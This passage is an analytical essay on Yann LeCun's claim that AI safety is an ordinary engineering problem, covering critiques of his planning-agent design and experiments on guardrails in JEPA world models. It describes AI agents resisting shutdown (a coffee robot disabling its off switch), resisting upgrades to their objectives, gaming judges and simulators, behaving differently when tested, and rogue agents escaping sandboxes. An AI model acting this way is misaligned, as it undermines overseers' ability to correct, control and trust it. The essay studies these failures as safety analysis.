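LeCun most often compares AI to the jet engine. According to 21st Century Chronicle, he said at a press event that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930, before the turbojet was invented, how to make one safe. He told Fridman that engineers spent decades improving their designs and can now fly a two-engine airliner halfway round the world, without having discovered a general principle of engine safety. He also said that manufacturers such as General Electric have no separate group for turbojet safety, because a better engine is a safer one. He told TIME that people who fear one small mistake with a superintelligence would be fatal are imagining that someone would build the first transatlantic jet and fill it with a thousand passengers without testing it.

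In July 2025, LeCun said an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as one's next airliner was to blow up. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, pointed out that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world and that AI has hardly any regulation. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs careful testing and government approval, but that chatbots do not because their risk of major harm is small. His account of engines, however, leaves out government approval. Engine makers test their own products, but public authorities decide which engines may fly and independent investigators study the crashes. Aviation therefore has several separate safety groups, even if the manufacturers have none.

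TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's account, pointing out that the trial and error that made flying safe also killed thousands of passengers. The industry could learn from those deaths because of the nature of engine failures.

Engineers can usually see failures during testing. If an engine sheds a blade on a test stand, its designers see it happen, and the engine behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Bengio worries that AI models can already tell when someone is testing them. Such a model might pass every test and behave differently afterwards, and its developers would go on trusting it.

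Engine failures also tend to stay local. An airliner can land on its remaining engine, and an airline can ground every aircraft with the same fault. Copies of an AI model share all their faults, and users may be running millions of copies when the first one fails. LeCun expects one or two open-source models to dominate, much as Linux does on servers, with the whole industry building on them. He argues that this makes software safer because more people look for bugs. That is a fair point, but a fault they all missed would be in every system built on the model.

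Even after the worst air crash, other people are still alive to find the cause and change the design. Some of LeCun's critics, the best known of whom is the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, fear that a very capable agent's first serious failure could be one that nobody has a chance to correct. Unlike an engine, an agent might resist repair if being repaired would stop it from reaching its goal.

LeCun answers that no such agent will appear suddenly. He expects systems about as intelligent as a cat or a parrot to come first, and engineers to learn to write guardrails for these before they build anything smarter. Many groups will be working at once, he argues, and if one group's system goes rogue, others can use theirs against it as "my smart AI police". Those systems would need to be free of the faults that made the first one go rogue, which is harder to ensure if most of the industry has built on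 the same one or two models.

His point about gradual progress is stronger. Faults in a weak system do little damage, and engineers who have fixed hundreds of them will know much more than they do now. The main dispute is how much of that knowledge would carry over to stronger systems. A guardrail might hold in a robot with a cat's intelligence only because the robot cannot find a way around it. Years of good results would then be little evidence that the same guardrail would hold in a more intelligent robot. Jet engines did not pose this problem, because they did not get better at finding weaknesses in their own safety features as they became more powerful.

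LeCun has sometimes sounded as if designers could not fail. He wrote on Twitter that intelligent systems would have to be "specifically designed" to take over, and that "we will obviously design them to not do so". A critic in *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* took this to dismiss the possibility of alignment failure, but guessed that LeCun would back down if pressed. In the Fridman interview he more or less did, accepting that systems will sometimes do unexpected things because a guardrail was wrong, but calling it "ridiculous" to think a slight mistake would kill everyone.

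### What he has claimed since leaving Meta

LeCun's public statements have become more confident since he left Meta. Forlini's article of 1 October 2026 was headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Eleven days later in Seoul, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had raised fears of losing control of AI, he said that developing AI was safer than building jets, given proper safety standards, as 박 reported. In 2025 he had rated the two as about equally risky. The condition matters because Thompson had objected that AI mostly lacks such standards.

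*‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun was also asked about recent cases of AI agents going rogue, and that he blamed leaky sandboxes. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that should stop a program from affecting anything outside it. Engineers can fix leaks, so this explanation fits his view that safety is an engineering problem. But although a leak lets an agent act outside its sandbox, it does not explain why the agent did so, and an agent with good guardrails should have kept to its task anyway. LeCun could say that these agents ran on language models, which he already considers unsafe, but then better sandboxes would fix only part of the problem.

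In the 2026 interview with Manyika, LeCun did not repeat the argument about guardrails. He predicted that AI would remain a tool for scientists "for a long time", and compared their relationship with it to that of an adviser and a PhD student, except that the student is supposed to become independent. Even if AI systems become better than scientists at research, he said, "we will still be their boss", since people will be using AI for their own purposes. A PhD student has reasons to listen to an adviser, such as wanting the degree. An AI system would follow directions only if its designers had made it do so, which is the purpose of the guardrail of submission.

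AMI Labs, his new company, promises AI that plans its actions "subject to safety guardrails". It intends to work on industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. The turbojet comparison fits these uses fairly well, because factory staff are likely to notice a failing controller and can shut it down, and medical products already have to pass outside tests. The comparison is much weaker for a general-purpose agent that acts for millions of people online. In its public statement, the company does not explain what its guardrails are, whether they are penalties or strict limits, or how it will test them.

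## Can the costs be written so that the agent stays safe?

LeCun's case for safety depends on guardrails that engineers have yet to write. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who researches full-time how to give brain-like AI good motives, examined what the 2022 paper contributes to writing them. Everything specific he found about the intrinsic cost came to a few paragraphs, with no pseudocode. He thinks that an agent like LeCun's might turn out controllable and kind if someone worked out what to put in the intrinsic cost, but that LeCun's own suggestions would lead to the opposite.

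### Hunger, pain and curiosity

Byrnes pointed out that three of the drives in the paper, hunger (for battery charge), pain and curiosity, give the agent reasons to resist control. If people might not recharge its battery, the agent can lower its expected cost by sweet-talking them or by finding a way to charge itself without asking. An agent that avoids pain has a reason to make sure nobody can hurt it. A curious agent has a reason to escape from people who might leave it with nothing new to do.

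These illustrate instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to stay alive, gain resources and stop others from changing its goals, because doing so helps it reach that goal.

Byrnes considered whether engineers could leave the three drives out. But an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and he thinks that even the goal of designing a better solar cell would give it similar reasons to seek control. LeCun's later lectures illustrate the difficulty, since they dropped hunger but kept curiosity and the task objective, which is a goal like designing the solar cell.

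The other reply is that people could treat their machines well. Human employees also feel hunger and curiosity, and most are pleasant to work with. Byrnes answered that employees have other motives, including kindness and respect for norms. A sociopath feels hunger and pain, and may cooperate for years to win someone's trust before betraying it. Engineers would have to build the agent to value kindness for its own sake.

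### The coffee argument

Researchers had already argued about instrumental convergence in public. In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article, that intelligence is only a means of pursuing goals, and that AI systems have no survival instinct because they did not evolve by natural selection. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and the exchange that followed is recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

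Stuart Russell replied with a deliberately simple mathematical example. An agent with no fear, hatred or survival instinct is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the person. The agent's best policy includes pressing the button, because doing so raises its chance of fetching the coffee and carries no penalty.

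Zador doubted that this would be the best plan outside the example. He argued that killing people invites retaliation, perhaps from robots that people have built for protection, so a robot with limited powers would be safer leaving them alone. He may well be right about a weak robot, but its good behaviour would then depend on its weakness, and people who worry about AI are worried about stronger robots. Zador added that an omnipotent robot could simply put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid robots that nobody can switch off.

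LeCun argued that once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off. That is true, but in Russell's example the robot presses the button before delivering the coffee. LeCun also argued that simple terms in the objective would easily prevent such behaviour, and that leaving them out would be like building cars without brakes.

A simple term that puts a large cost on harming a person fixes Russell's example, because the robot no longer gains by pressing the button. But the robot still does better if nobody switches it off, so a good search will find the lowest-cost plan that the new term doesn't cover. It might lock the door behind it, or tell the colleague nearest the switch that someone wants her upstairs. Engineers can add a term against each trick, but only once they have thought of it.

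LeCun wrote that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and do so when bad effects emerge. He expected this to be much easier with machines than with people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. However, his 2022 paper made the intrinsic cost immutable.

Both positions can hold if the running agent's cost stays fixed and engineers install a new one in the next version. But the agent then has to let them replace it. An agent that minimises its present cost will predict that a successor with a different cost would score worse on the present one, so it has a reason to avoid the upgrade. Engineers would need another guardrail to prevent that.

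LeCun also said that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hard-wired objectives do. That may be true of animals, but an agent that plans by search adds up predicted costs, so a reduction of 0.02 counts the same whether it comes from a charged battery or from staying switched on.

Later in the debate he told Russell that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Objectives were used only in training, he said, so the systems could not spontaneously depart from what they had learned. He also said that nobody had a good design for a machine that finds new strategies for meeting an objective in the real world. The 2022 paper proposes such a machine, so this reassurance does not apply to it.

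Bengio suggested that part of the disagreement might be about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance that people could fix misaligned values, but Russell was not.

### Why a cost that stops at zero does not limit effort

On Twitter, LeCun also gave "doomers" a mathematical reason not to worry, saying that engineers only design machines that minimise costs, that cost functions have a lower bound at zero, and that minimising them "can't cause divergence unless you're really stupid".

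A lower bound on the cost prevents one kind of runaway. An agent whose cost falls to zero once it has paid the rent has no reason to keep earning, whereas an agent that scores a point for every pound it earns can always improve its score by earning more. The safety comes entirely from the bound, because minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative.

LeCun's design may not have this bound, since his 2022 paper described pleasure as "low or negative" cost. *Yann LeCun: We only design machines that minimize costs*, a blog post that quotes the tweet, adds that some costs will never reach zero, because good outcomes involve trade-offs or scarce resources. An agent whose cost always stays a little above zero can always gain from more resources and control.

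Even a cost that can reach zero does not limit the agent's effort, because the agent can't be certain of reaching it. Suppose the coffee robot has a cost of 0 if the cup is on the desk by ten o'clock and 1 if it isn't. A planner that minimises the average cost therefore minimises the chance of failure. It will prefer a plan with a 1 per cent chance of failure to one with 2 per cent, and a plan with 0.1 per cent to either. The robot could keep lowering that chance by making a spare cup, keeping colleagues out of the corridor, and checking the desk through a second camera in case the first is faulty.

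One remedy is to charge the robot for effort. Let each action cost *p*, and suppose fetching coffee takes 60 actions. There is a 2 per cent chance that a colleague will switch the robot off just before it hands over the cup, and one extra action would disable the switch. The robot has three options:

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stay at the desk | 1 |
| Fetch coffee, leave the switch alone | about 60*p* + 0.02 |
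| Fetch coffee, disable the switch | 61*p* |

Disabling the switch is worthwhile for the robot whenever *p* is below about 0.02, but the robot will fetch coffee only if *p* is below about 0.016. Any value of *p* low enough for the robot to do its job is therefore also low enough for it to disable the switch.

The remedy works if people are less likely to interfere. If the colleague has only a 0.1 per cent chance of switching the robot off, a penalty of 0.005 per action is enough. The robot still fetches the coffee but leaves the switch alone, since disabling it would add a penalty of 0.005 to avoid an expected loss of 0.001. To set the penalty correctly, engineers need to know how likely people are to interfere and how easily the agent could stop them, and a more capable agent will find ways to do so in fewer actions.

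### Teaching a machine to recognise happiness

An agent with some motives that work against human control might still behave well if its kinder motives were stronger, as they often are in people. LeCun suggested such motives in a few phrases about human company, praise, joy and pain. He gave no method, so Byrnes had to guess one and invited LeCun to correct him.

In Byrnes's version, people watch video from the robot's early, random movements and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether it is in their company, whether the humans are experiencing joy, whether someone is praising the robot, and whether someone is in pain. Engineers combine the ratings into one score, which pain lowers. They train a neural network to predict the score for any frame, freeze the network, and put it inside the intrinsic cost.

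Byrnes then asked what such an agent might find ideal. Suppose it straps a crowd of people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips until, delirious, they repeatedly thank it for leaving the drips on. If the questions are weighted equally, this scene could score 10 on each of the four good questions, minus 1 for pain, for a total of 39, the highest possible score. A pleasant afternoon in an office might score 20.

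Byrnes chose the scene as one of a nearly endless number of odd cases that the network would misjudge, not as a prediction that an agent would do exactly this. He noted that he doesn't seek out heroin himself, although it would presumably feel good. One reader objected that, on some theories of welfare, the people in the beds really would be better off. Byrnes replied that believers in those theories would also regret switching on the agent, since they had no strong reason to expect even that outcome from it.

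### Errors that the agent's own search finds

The frozen network will also have to score scenes quite unlike the frames that people rated. Neural networks often handle such out-of-distribution inputs badly. Byrnes argued that in LeCun's agent, the network in the intrinsic cost may misjudge unfamiliar scenes, and the critic, which learned from the agent's past, may misjudge unfamiliar plans. Once agents can invent new technology, many of the plans open to them will be unlike anything in history.

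The agent's search makes both problems worse because it looks for low costs, including those that are low only by mistake. Byrnes imagined an agent that enjoys films of happy people because the network scores them as if they were actual happy people. The agent starts making its own films and discovers that a certain texture gets an absurdly good score. This seems harmless until people want to switch the film off and the agent has a reason to stop them.

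A more thorough search can make such an agent behave worse. Suppose the agent knows one familiar plan with a cost of 30, which the critic estimates correctly. Every unfamiliar plan costs 50, but the critic's estimates vary randomly around that, with a standard deviation of 10. If the agent considers ten unfamiliar plans, the lowest estimate will typically be about 35, so it will choose the familiar plan. If it considers a thousand, the lowest estimate will typically be about 18, so it will choose a plan that really costs 50.

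Learning agents already exploit human judges in this way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of AI systems finding unexpected solutions. In one, researchers trained a robot claw to grasp objects by having people compare video clips of its attempts. The robot learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers noticed the trick, so they were able to fix the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

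In the 2019 debate, LeCun suggested that if machines ever became clever enough to get round the objectives people set, people could build equally clever machines to set the objectives. He compared these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which tries to tell real images from those another model produces. Bengio answered that discriminators tend to be biased, and that training the image model against a fixed discriminator doesn't work because the image model ends up producing a single kind of output. Developers avoid this by letting the discriminator learn as well, but LeCun's intrinsic cost is fixed by design.

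Engineers could add a penalty for unfamiliar plans. In the example, a penalty of 15 would raise the lowest of the thousand estimates to about 33, and the agent would go back to the familiar plan. But it would also reject an unfamiliar plan that really cost 20. Byrnes thinks this is the beginning of a promising idea, but the obvious versions would cripple an agent's ability to learn new things or do research.

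### A fixed cost and a changing picture of the world

A reader pointed out that the intrinsic cost scores the agent's own description of the world, not raw video. This is consistent with the slides LeCun presented in April 2022.

Byrnes replied that this might help the network with unfamiliar scenes, but he did not see why it would remove the problem. It would also make the labelling harder, because people can rate a video frame, but the agent's description consists of numbers that partly record how it is thinking about the scene. For example, someone might feel well physically but be in distress, and the right rating would depend on which of these the agent was thinking about.

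Byrnes also said he was confused about how a cost that must never change could be computed from a description that keeps changing as the agent learns.

Suppose a robot's perception describes each scene with a thousand numbers, and after training the 412th happens to be high whenever a person is close. Engineers train a network on these descriptions to produce a high cost when a person is too close, and then freeze the network. The robot keeps learning, and eventually the 412th number tracks the brightness of the room, while several other numbers together show how close people are. The frozen network still responds to the 412th number, so the robot now avoids bright rooms and bumps into people.

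Engineers could prevent this by freezing perception and the world model too, but then the agent would stop learning, and LeCun wants it to correct its model whenever a prediction fails. They could also connect the cost directly to sensors, whose readings keep their meaning. This would work for battery charge, heat and the force on the robot's body, but no sensor measures whether a bystander is in pain. A cost that took only sensor readings could also score the present but not a plan, because LeCun's world model predicts abstract descriptions, not readings. Another trained module could turn the descriptions back into readings, but it too would have to adapt as the descriptions changed.

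### The repairs that readers proposed

One reader suggested treating "immutable" as "very slow to change". Engineers would update the intrinsic cost cautiously, between versions of the agent, and would limit changes to the higher levels of the world model to the same pace. Separate networks would translate the agent's descriptions into text people could read. The costs, and people's understanding of the agent, could then keep up with what it learned. The reader thought the highest levels might have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time. This would largely solve the puzzle, but the agent's broadest ideas about the world could be five years out of date.

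Someone else asked why LeCun would need people to rate frames at all, since a model trained to predict video and text might learn how people feel, and engineers could then query it. Byrnes answered that engineers can't query a model that only predicts the next frame. They would have to add a step that uses labelled examples. His reconstruction already included that step, and he did not think the hard problems lay there.

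Another proposal was to give the cost a better target, such as how people today would judge a future if they knew all about it and nobody had coerced or manipulated them. The drugged crowd would then score badly, because most people today would be horrified by it. Byrnes agreed that it was easy to improve on LeCun's suggestions, but he wanted a strong reason to believe an agent wouldn't want to kill people. He said nobody, himself included, had a proposal that provided one. Even with a perfect target, the critic could learn it wrongly, and the agent relies on the critic's estimates when it plans.

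Byrnes guesses that the human brain's equivalent of the intrinsic cost would fit into hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, and that a machine would need only some of them. But nobody knows what those lines are. A reader suggested that GPT-4 had already picked up human moral reasoning from text. Byrnes replied that GPT-4 is a different kind of system, and that he knew of no method for turning films or text into a plausible human intrinsic cost.

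He also makes a stronger claim, that an agent built on LeCun's suggestions would almost definitely want to kill people. This depends on his guesses about what LeCun meant and on the agent's odd motives turning out to be deadly. His weaker claim, that nobody has a cost that engineers have strong reason to trust, needs much less support, and the phrases in LeCun's paper don't refute it.

### What can be proved about fixed objectives

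Byrnes argued from examples, while Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set out to prove something more general in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer's true preferences give every outcome a value between −1 and 1. These preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent gets a simpler version, the proxy, and chooses whatever scores best on it. The agent is so capable that it knows exactly how its environment works. An outcome can be a whole history of events, so LeCun's sum of costs along a plan could serve as a proxy.

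They define catastrophe using two baselines. One is the value of acting with no information. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the value of letting a superintelligent agent pursue an arbitrary objective, which they expect to be much worse because the agent would rearrange the world to suit a goal unrelated to what people want. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these baselines.

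Their first theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's true preferences that the proxy must contain for the agent to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D / p

D grows with the gap between the threshold and the arbitrary-objective baseline, and is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The other quantity, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem uses the outcome with the highest chance. If p is small, any one safe outcome will probably be impossible in the agent's actual environment, so the proxy has to identify about 1/p safe outcomes.

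The proof assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and that the proxy ranks some outcome highest. It also assumes that whether the agent can reach an outcome is independent of whether the outcome is good. Finally, it assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so you can't learn anything about one outcome's value from another's. Human preferences violate this last assumption, because someone who dislikes one traffic accident will dislike a similar one. Marklund and colleagues therefore proved a second version in which similar outcomes form groups with the same value. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that grouping helps little, because if an agent can't reach one outcome in a group, it probably can't reach the others either.

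The theorem is alarming only if D is large or p is small. If the threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary-objective baseline is 0.001 after an allowance for its variation, and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. That is half a megabyte, about as much text as a novel, which developers could easily supply. Half a megabyte might not be enough, since this is a minimum, but the theorem doesn't show that the task is impossible. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers, though these are estimates that don't follow from the proof. For a coding agent, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might need millions or billions of outcomes.

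Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy is based on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent reduces the number of cuts by loosening the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. They accept that engineers can usually patch a particular failure once it is found, but argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

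Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence. They also prove that an agent kept close to harmless, uninformed behaviour can still do better than that behaviour with a suitable proxy. This holds however little information the proxy contains, as long as some uninformed policies are better than others. Developers already limit language models similarly, by keeping them close to an earlier version during reinforcement learning or stopping training early. The same limits would make it harder for LeCun's agent to find plans that nobody had thought of.

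The theorems fit LeCun's 2022 design fairly well, because its intrinsic cost is fixed and scores predicted states, though his agent's world model and search would be imperfect. They do not cover the updatable objectives he defended in 2019, and Marklund and colleagues say a designer might avoid the problem by continuing to correct the proxy while the agent works. LeCun therefore has a better answer to the theorems if he drops the rule that nobody may change the intrinsic cost.

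### Who writes the guardrails, and for whom?

If people are going to keep correcting an agent's objective, some of them must have the authority to do so. In the 2019 debate, LeCun said that part of the objective should be trainable so that the agents' "handlers" could teach them to behave properly. He didn't say who the handlers would be.

His example of successful correction was his own employer, Facebook. He wrote that it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier, and had also limited the spread of clickbait. Russell answered that this proved Russell's own point, because the company had given the wrong objective to a platform that was not superintelligent but reached billions of people for hours every day. He added that people could not switch the platform off because it belonged to a corporation with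 another fixed objective, profit.

Facebook's engineers could measure clicks accurately, and their systems did pursue them, but some of the harm fell on users who had no say in that choice. Even a guardrail that works as designed may protect its designers better than it protects anyone else. In Byrnes's reconstruction, the people who rate the video frames, and whoever writes their instructions, would decide what counts as joy or pain.

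Bengio raised this concern in the debate too, writing that the alignment problem also applies to powerful people and companies, because their interests can conflict with the common good and AI could concentrate more power in their hands. He wanted to prevent any person, company or AI from having too much power. At the time, he also hoped that machines could learn values more robustly than people can write them as hard rules. By January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he was relying instead on his predictor without goals, which could also act as an independent check on AI agents.

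LeCun told Russell that such problems had nothing to do with AI as such and belonged to law, economics, policy and ethics. He rightly added that societies have spent millennia writing rules for governments and companies. But his design gives a user, or a bystander in the robot's corridor, no way to object to a guardrail or ask for a new one. Until the law provides a way to do so, the engineers who write the first guardrails will have to rely on somebody's idea of harm, and most of those engineers will probably work for the company that sells the agent.

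## Do guardrail costs work in the world models built so far?

No matter who writes the guardrails, they can only work if the world model predicts accurately enough to trigger them. A few groups that have built planners on JEPA world models have added safety rules and counted how often the planners broke them.

### Planning towards a goal

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Meta's researchers trained a version of their video model on 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings to predict the results of actions. A planner built on this version could grasp and move objects in places absent from its training data. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) reports that these places were two laboratories with Franka arms, a common research robot, and that the planner took 16 seconds per action. A comparable planner built on a model that generates video took about four minutes.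 People supplied the subgoals, so the robot did not have to break the task into steps.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, worked on simpler simulated tasks in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*. Their agent had to cross a room through a door in a dividing wall, or find its way through a small maze. Planners of this kind usually minimise the distance between the predicted representation and the representation of the goal. That can leave the search stuck at a plan that no small change improves, so they trained the representations to make distance reflect roughly how long the agent would take to arrive. In 200 wall tests, their best version succeeded 71 per cent of the time when the agent took small steps and 96 per cent when it took larger ones, compared with 55 and 89 per cent for a standard JEPA. In 80 maze tests, it succeeded 63 per cent of the time,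 compared with 54 per cent for the standard JEPA.

None of these planners had a guardrail cost; they minimised only a measure of distance from the goal. In the wall simulation, hitting the wall only slowed the agent down, and Destrade and colleagues suggest that collisions in the training data may even have helped the model learn. Huang has proposed a way to add constraints to a JEPA planner as a separate module, but his only experiment tested whether the model could ignore noise in a toy system.

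The planners also do much worse on long tasks. Several of the studies below use LeWorldModel, a JEPA world model that LeCun co-authored in 2026. One of its standard tests is Push-T, in which the planner pushes a T-shaped block into position. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) measured a success rate of about 90 per cent on the test published with the model. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) required the planner to complete the task from start to finish, and LeWorldModel succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time. Their improved version reached 52 per cent. They explain that earlier tests covered shorter stretches, so prediction errors had less time to build up. A guardrail on a long plan has to rely on the same predictions.

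### A penalty on predicted collisions

In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing a guardrail cost as LeCun defined it. They built a simulated parking benchmark with 96 scenarios in each of three settings: a car, a tractor with a trailer, and a car in a photorealistic copy of a real car park. They counted a run as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or, with the trailer, jackknifed. A safe run succeeded if the vehicle ended within 0.8 metres and 15 degrees of its target.

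For one planner, they trained a small network to predict from LeWorldModel's representations how much clearance the vehicle would have. They then added a large penalty to the cost of any plan with negative predicted clearance. The planner still had many unsafe runs, and a different method, a shield that rejects plans outright, had none:

| Planner | Car | Tractor and trailer | Car, realistic images |
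|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on predicted collisions | 29% parked, 37% unsafe | 35% parked, 42% unsafe | 57% parked, 13% unsafe |
| Shield with a calibrated margin | 84% parked, 0% unsafe | 82% parked, 0% unsafe | 99% parked, 0% unsafe |

The remaining runs ended without a violation but also without parking.

Kim, Yuceel and colleagues give two reasons why the penalty failed, both of which also came up with the coffee robot. The world model and the clearance network can together miss a collision, and the rest of the cost can outweigh a finite penalty. The researchers report results for only one weight, so the experiment does not show how much each reason contributed.

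The parking tests also gave some support to LeCun's expectation that machines that plan will cope with new situations better than machines that imitate. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues fine-tuned a large NVIDIA robot model on recorded parking runs. It parked the car every time when they replayed scenarios from its training, but in new scenarios it parked 16 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent of its runs were unsafe. Their own planner, with the shield switched off, parked the car in 75 per cent of the new scenarios.

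### Hazards that the camera cannot see

A guardrail can also fail because the sensors never pick up the hazard. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a real Franka arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72°C. They used a safety filter rather than adding a cost to the robot's objective. The filter is a separate program that predicts danger and, when the danger is too high, replaces the robot's intended action with a safer one, in this case lifting the pan.

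Each version of the filter had 20 trials. The version with both an ordinary camera and an infrared camera lifted the pan every time, while the version with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 85 per cent of trials.

The camera-only model could easily have passed a quick check beforehand. A simple classifier that read its encoded images labelled 87 per cent of them correctly as safe or unsafe, but most of the images were safe. When Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy weighted the two classes equally, accuracy fell to 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

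A third model partly solved the problem. It received only ordinary images, but during training it also had to reconstruct the matching infrared ones. With its filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often earlier than necessary because the model still could not measure the heat. The robot therefore needed the infrared camera only in training, but the engineers had to know in advance that temperature mattered.

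They also simulated a vehicle that starts on a hot plate and has to leave before it overheats. The ordinary camera shows burn marks only after the vehicle has left the plate. The filter trained on both ordinary and infrared images drove the vehicle off in time. The filter trained only on ordinary images learned to keep the vehicle on the plate, where it overheated, but the predicted score was good because no burn marks were visible.

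### How conformal calibration widens a margin

Engineers can't remove every prediction error, but they can measure past errors and leave enough room for them. Conformal calibration does this with a known failure rate.

Suppose a world model predicts how close a robot's arm will pass to a glass. Engineers record 19 new runs and compare the predicted distance with the real one. The three largest errors are 4, 6 and 9 centimetres. To cover 90 per cent of future errors, they take the 18th smallest error, which is 6 centimetres, and have the planner reject any plan predicted to pass within 6 centimetres of the glass. They reason that the error on the next run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest recorded error. For 95 per cent they would use the 19th, which is 9 centimetres. For 99 per cent they would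 need at least 99 runs.

To set the margin from *n* recorded runs with an accepted failure rate α, engineers rank the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. They do not need to know why the model makes mistakes, but the next run must be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same mix of situations. If they recorded the 19 runs in daylight, the margin may be too small at night.

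Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy calibrated a threshold this way in a second task, in which the arm tipped an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. More than five spilled grains counted as a failure. Before calibration, the camera-only model had put the chance of a spill below 20 per cent for over half of the movements that went on to cause one. The researchers recorded 50 spills and aimed to let through at most 12 per cent of the movements that would cause a spill. The formula set the new threshold at the sixth-lowest probability that each model had given to any of the 50. For the camera-only model this was 2 per cent, so the robot had to stop whenever the model put the chance of a spill at 2 per cent or more. For a model that also used a touch sensor, it was 24 per cent.

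They then ran 50 new trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one. Both versions spilled rice in 14 per cent of the trials with a full bottle, close to the target. With an empty bottle, which was harmless to pour, the robot with the touch sensor poured 60 per cent of the time and the camera-only robot 18 per cent. Calibration limited the camera-only robot's spills by stopping it from pouring most of the time, whether or not the bottle held any rice.

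### Building the margin into the planner

Nath and colleagues put calibrated margins inside the planner and tested them on three simulated tasks, using 35 random start-goal pairs for each. A two-jointed arm had to keep one joint within a narrow range of angles, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. For each task, they trained a classifier on labelled images to recognise states that broke the rule, then made the planner treat those states as forbidden.

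They calibrated both the classifier's errors and the world model's. At each step, the planner calculates how far the true state could be from the prediction, and it accepts a plan only if every state within that distance is allowed. Because a plan can fail at any step, they divide the accepted failure rate among the steps. A ten-step plan with an overall rate of 10 per cent allows 1 per cent per step.

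The table gives the percentage of runs that kept to the rule.

| Planner | Joint angle | Cube height | Rope and obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Learned constraint | 100 | 25 | 78 |
| Learned constraint, familiar states only | 100 | 31 | 69 |
| Constraint, familiar states and calibrated margins | 100 | 94 | 100 |

The cube task was hard because the arm tended to lift the cube high, which Nath and colleagues attribute to the model's training. Forbidding high lifts outright prevented them in only a quarter of runs. Restricting the planner to states like those in its data, much like the penalty on unfamiliar plans discussed earlier, made little difference by itself. Most of the improvement came from the calibrated margins. In the rope task, the margins modestly reduced how often the planner reached its goal, from every run with no constraint to 89 per cent. Nath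 and colleagues also planned with a real rope and real arms, but without the safety constraints.

The shield in the parking study applies its margin to physical positions. One network converts LeWorldModel's predicted representations into the vehicle's future position and heading, and another marks the obstacles in the current image. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues calibrated the motion predictions on 1,000 recorded runs. They scored each run by its largest error at any step, so one margin covers the whole plan with 95 per cent probability. The planner checks whether the vehicle could follow a plan and then brake to a stop without hitting anything, wherever the vehicle might be within the margin. If it couldn't, the planner keeps only the part of the plan from which the vehicle can still stop safely.

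The shield had no violations in 288 runs, though a true violation rate of up to about 1 per cent would fit that result. It also improved the parking, whereas the threshold did not improve performance on the rice task. With the trailer, switching off the shield cut the success rate from 82 to 60 per cent and raised the unsafe rate from 0 to 34 per cent. With the shield but no margin, the success rate was 73 per cent and some runs were unsafe. In one scenario, the planner with the penalty jackknifed after 5.7 seconds, while the shielded planner reversed, pulled forward and parked in 25.4 seconds.

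Zhong and colleagues, who work for a Chinese robotics company, took safety out of the learned model. Their shield is a fixed program that contains the robot's dimensions, joint limits and stopping distance, and rejects any plan that violates these constraints. The world model only ranks the plans that pass. If none pass, the robot stops, then backs up, then looks for more plans, and finally calls a person.

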